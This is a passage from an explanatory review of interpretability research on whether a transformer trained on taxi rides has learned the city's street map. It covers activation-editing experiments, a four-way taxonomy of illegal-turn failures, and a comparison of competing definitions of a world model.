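To test this, Beckmann and colleagues took 400 states from late in rides where nothing had gone wrong, and added a wrong intersection's feature that was already partly active. As they strengthened the edit, the model's top turn became illegal in 18%, 42% and then 48% of cases. All of these turns were legal at the intersection whose feature they had added. Adding the true intersection's feature never caused an illegal turn, while adding a random direction caused one in up to 12% of cases. This is strong evidence that placing the taxi at the wrong intersection can lead the model to make illegal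 turns, though it doesn't show how many of the model's own errors arise this way.

### Why most slips do no harm

In 1,500 stress rides, a wrong intersection had the strongest signal at 1.52% of steps. A 60-move ride would average about 0.9 such steps, yet more than 90% of stress rides never leave the graph.

One reason is that the intersections most likely to replace the correct one have similar features to it, and usually the same exits. In the typical slip from which the model recovered, the two features had a cosine similarity of 0.65 and the two intersections shared all their exits.

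The other reason is that the model works out the taxi's location from several past positions, so one mistake doesn't necessarily ruin the next estimate. Beckmann and colleagues selected 400 mistakes that put the taxi at least two moves from its true location and that the model corrected on the next move. They paired each with an error-free state at the same point in a ride. When they erased all but the last three past positions, the model got the next location right 43.5% of the time after a mistake, compared with 74% after an error-free state. The older positions therefore matter more after a mistake.

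These figures cover only slips that the model corrected, so they don't show how often it recovers. In a separate count, the right intersection ranked first again within five moves in 67.8% of cases. The other slips, about a third, lasted longer or ended in an illegal turn.

The small models rank the wrong intersection first less often than the large ones. The small next-token model does so at 0.56% of steps, about 2.7 times less often than the large one, and it leaves the graph on 2.6 times fewer stress rides. The small NextLat model makes this error at only 0.24% of steps, but it leaves the graph on 2.7% of rides, not much below the next-token model's 3.3%. The number of these errors therefore can't be all that determines how often a model makes illegal turns.

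### Deep in a ride and far from the destination

Illegal turns cluster in states that Beckmann and colleagues call "deep-and-far," where the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. The training rides almost never reach such states, but 57.4% of the illegal turns in stress rides occur there.

On ordinary rides, the write weakens with distance from the destination but strengthens as the ride goes on. In deep-and-far states, it instead drops sharply. Noise increases with the number of moves, so the true signal is weak in these states when the noise is strongest. The write is also weaker at intersections whose features have many close neighbors and on routes to which the model assigns low probability.

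The destination affects the write even when the taxi's route stays the same. Beckmann and colleagues took 800 partial stress rides and changed only the destination token, from a place 1 to 5 moves away to another 30 to 69 moves away. The write fell in 86.5% of cases, by a median of 59. They suspect the model has learned this adjustment, but they don't know what it is for. Changing the destination also changes how probable the existing route is, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

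The detour test leads to similar states. A single override weakens the write no more than a move the model chooses itself, but repeated overrides push the taxi away from its destination along an improbable route. Of the detour states, 32.3% came after at least 40 moves with at least 20 still to go, compared with 15.0% in stress rides and 0.4% in ordinary rides.

Beckmann and colleagues suggest training on deep-and-far rides but have not tried it. If that removed most illegal turns and left the internal map much the same, it would be good evidence for their explanation. Even so, about 43% of the illegal turns in stress rides happen outside deep-and-far states.

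### Four kinds of failure

Beckmann and colleagues took 1,681 illegal turns from stress rides and sorted them by the model's activations just before each turn. They then applied the same sorting rules to illegal turns in the detour and compression tests.

| Failure | State of the activations | Stress | Detours | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | A wrong intersection is strongest, and its feature overlaps with the true one (cosine above 0.2) | 24.7% | 32.7% | 24.9% |
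| Silent slip | The true intersection is strongest, but the illegal turn is legal at another active intersection | 23.9% | 9.0% | 21.7% |
| Full corruption | A wrong intersection is strongest, and its feature barely overlaps with the true one | 28.7% | 49.0% | 39.4% |
| Give-up slip | A feature that promotes stopping is active | 16.2% | 9.2% | 13.7% |

In the stress rides, almost all the remaining illegal turns were unlucky draws, and only 0.5% fit no category. But the rules make it easy to fit a category, so this low figure doesn't show that the explanation is nearly complete. A failure counts as a silent slip if the illegal turn is legal at any of the 12 strongest wrong intersections. In these cases, the turn is legal at a random intersection 32% of the time, so about 99% of sets of 12 random intersections would include at least one where it is legal (1 − 0.68¹²).

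The strongest wrong intersection permits the illegal turn in 55% of silent slips. This is well above 32%, but in the remaining 45% of slips that intersection can't be the source of the turn.

The repair experiments provide better evidence. Beckmann and colleagues made three kinds of edit at layer 18 and measured how much of the total probability of illegal turns each one removed:

- They removed the strongest wrong feature, except for the part that overlaps with the true one.
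- They cleared the noise by removing everything except the write from the 244 dimensions that hold most of the variation among intersection features.
- They restored the write to 509 wherever it was lower.

For fatal slips, the three edits removed 55%, 80% and 56% of the illegal probability. The median write in these states was 244, and the true and mistaken intersections typically shared only a third of their exits.

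Under full corruption, the edits removed 34%, 63% and 75%. The write was down to 171, and the strongest wrong intersection usually shared no exits with the true one. Removing that one feature helps less here because the noise comes from many features and the true signal is too weak.

Clearing the noise removed 90% of the probability assigned to illegal turns in silent slips. These turns therefore depend on activity among the intersection features, even though the categories can't show which intersection is responsible.

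As a control, the researchers made edits of the same size in random directions among the intersection features, without changing the write. When they repeated the repairs on the detour rides, these random edits removed at most 9% of the probability of illegal turns, so the size of the edits alone does not explain the repairs' effect.

Give-up slips, which happen late in rides when the destination is still far away, are harder to explain. Clearing the noise among the intersection features removed 74% of the probability of an illegal turn, but suppressing the signal to stop made almost no difference. In another experiment on 32 partial rides, Beckmann and colleagues reduced unusually large activity outside both the intersection features and the stopping signal. This lowered the probability of an illegal turn by 15.2 percentage points more than random edits did, although the noise stayed high.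 Something besides confusion between intersections seems to contribute to these slips.

### Giving the model the taxi's position

After every move, Beckmann and colleagues added the true intersection's feature at layer 11. This edit raised the compression score and improved the model's results on the other tests.

| Test | Without the edit | With the edit | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
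| Stress rides on the graph | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Adversarial detours completed | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

A weak position signal therefore seems to cause most of the illegal turns in the stress rides. The smaller effect on detours is less surprising, because many of those rides fail by ending in the wrong place. The edit doesn't remove the noise, so the remaining illegal turns could have the same cause or a different one. Beckmann and colleagues describe a random control for the repairs at single moves but not for this experiment.

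The edit also gives the model information it may not have learned, because a program follows the taxi on the true street graph and supplies the new location after each move. The model then needs to know only which exits each intersection has, not where those streets lead, so the edit would also help a model that had many of the destinations wrong. The improvement shows that losing the position causes failures, but evidence that the model has learned the connections has to come from elsewhere, such as the street probes and the model's accurate tracking on ordinary rides.

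It is also unclear why the write collapses in deep-and-far states and where the growing noise comes from.

This explanation doesn't apply to the two models trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues trained linear probes to read the current location and tested them at intersections they hadn't been trained on. The probes were right more than 99% of the time on the random-walk models, but 50.3% of the time on the shortest-path model and 33.2% on the noisy-shortest-path model. Those last two models may produce illegal turns because they never learned a good map of the whole city.

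### Flyovers and impossible streets

If Beckmann and colleagues are right, many false edges in the map drawn from the random-walk model appear where the model lost track of the taxi, and aren't streets it has learned.

When the model mistakes intersection 5 for intersection 4 in the small city and outputs North, Vafa and colleagues' algorithm may draw an edge from 5 to 1 that is labeled North but runs northwest. The label is correct for a real street that leaves 4. If the true and mistaken intersections are several blocks apart, the edge will probably cross other streets and become a flyover.

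This predicts that the far end of the false edge should be the place where the illegal turn leads from the mistaken intersection, which is 1 in this example. An evaluator could test this by reading the mistaken intersection from the activations just before the first illegal turn, following that turn on the real map, and checking whether the rest of the ride is legal from there. Comparing the place the turn leads to with the far end the algorithm picked would show how often the drawing records the jump correctly.

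Neither Vafa and colleagues nor Beckmann and colleagues ran this test. The repairs concern activations up to the first illegal turn, but where a false edge ends depends on the turns after it. The prediction is also clearest for fatal slips, which are only about a quarter of the failures. In a silent slip, the true intersection is still the strongest, so there may be no single mistaken place that the model continues from. There is good evidence that many false edges start because the model has lost its position, but it is still a conjecture that this also explains where they end.

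### Which definition should decide

The random-walk model has not recovered the map under the definition that Vafa and colleagues proposed in 2024, which requires a model to permit exactly the legal continuations after every valid beginning. Beckmann and colleagues reproduced the model's failures. The definition makes no exception for situations that are rare in training, so it also covers a legal ride that is still 20 moves from its destination after 60 moves.

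Balogh and Jelasity also judge a model by its outputs. They object to the sensitive probability thresholds in Vafa and colleagues' tests, but they agree that a probe can wrongly suggest that a model is sound, meaning that it always chooses a legal move. The teleportation experiments answer one objection to probes by showing that the random-walk model uses the location that can be read from its activations, but they don't show that the model is sound.

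The result is different under the definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, which concerns a network's internal states. A simple function can read the taxi's location from the model's activations, training greatly improves that readout, and changing the encoded location changes the next turn. The model therefore largely meets their conditions for a learned world model that affects what the network does. Beckmann and colleagues also refer to two conditions from philosophy, that a representation should have the same structure as what it represents and that the system should use that structure.

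Li, Viégas and Wattenberg prefer an internal definition partly because they think what often matters is whether good performance can carry over to new situations. The random-walk model's results are mixed. A decoder can still read the taxi's location with 99% accuracy on stress rides, which are much longer than most training trips. But the model often fails when a ride is both deep and far.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) takes a third approach. It recovers a world model from an agent's policy, the rule by which the agent chooses actions, and connects the existence of that model to how well the agent performs. The recovered model predicts how actions change the world, which for a taxi would include where each street leads. The paper also allows for agents that learn a world model but strongly violate the paper's conditions. Bad behavior therefore doesn't prove that an agent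 lacks a world model, even though good behavior can be evidence of one.

That distinction is central to the taxi dispute. Vafa and colleagues showed that the model's outputs don't recover the street map, and later work doesn't change this. They also concluded that the model's underlying map is incoherent and that this explains its trouble with detours. For the random-walk model, evidence from inside the network makes that explanation much less likely.

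One could still reasonably call the model's world model inadequate. In an automaton, the current state matters as much as the rules for moving between states, so a system that has learned the rules but loses its state on long rides doesn't reliably do what the automaton does. Beckmann and colleagues can reply that a driver with an accurate map can also get lost, and that such a driver needs help keeping track of where the car is, since a better map would make little difference.

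Someone who wants directions should judge the model by its outputs, because an illegal turn is just as bad whatever caused it. The internal evidence is more useful for fixing the model or predicting when it will fail. It suggests that long, indirect rides are the main problem and that training on such rides might help.

The internal map doesn't yet provide a map of an unsurveyed city, which Vafa and colleagues also hoped sequence models could do. To compute each intersection's feature, Beckmann and colleagues had to know where the taxi was at every step, which they worked out from the true street graph.

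Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply as of early October 2026, only a few weeks after the preprint came out.
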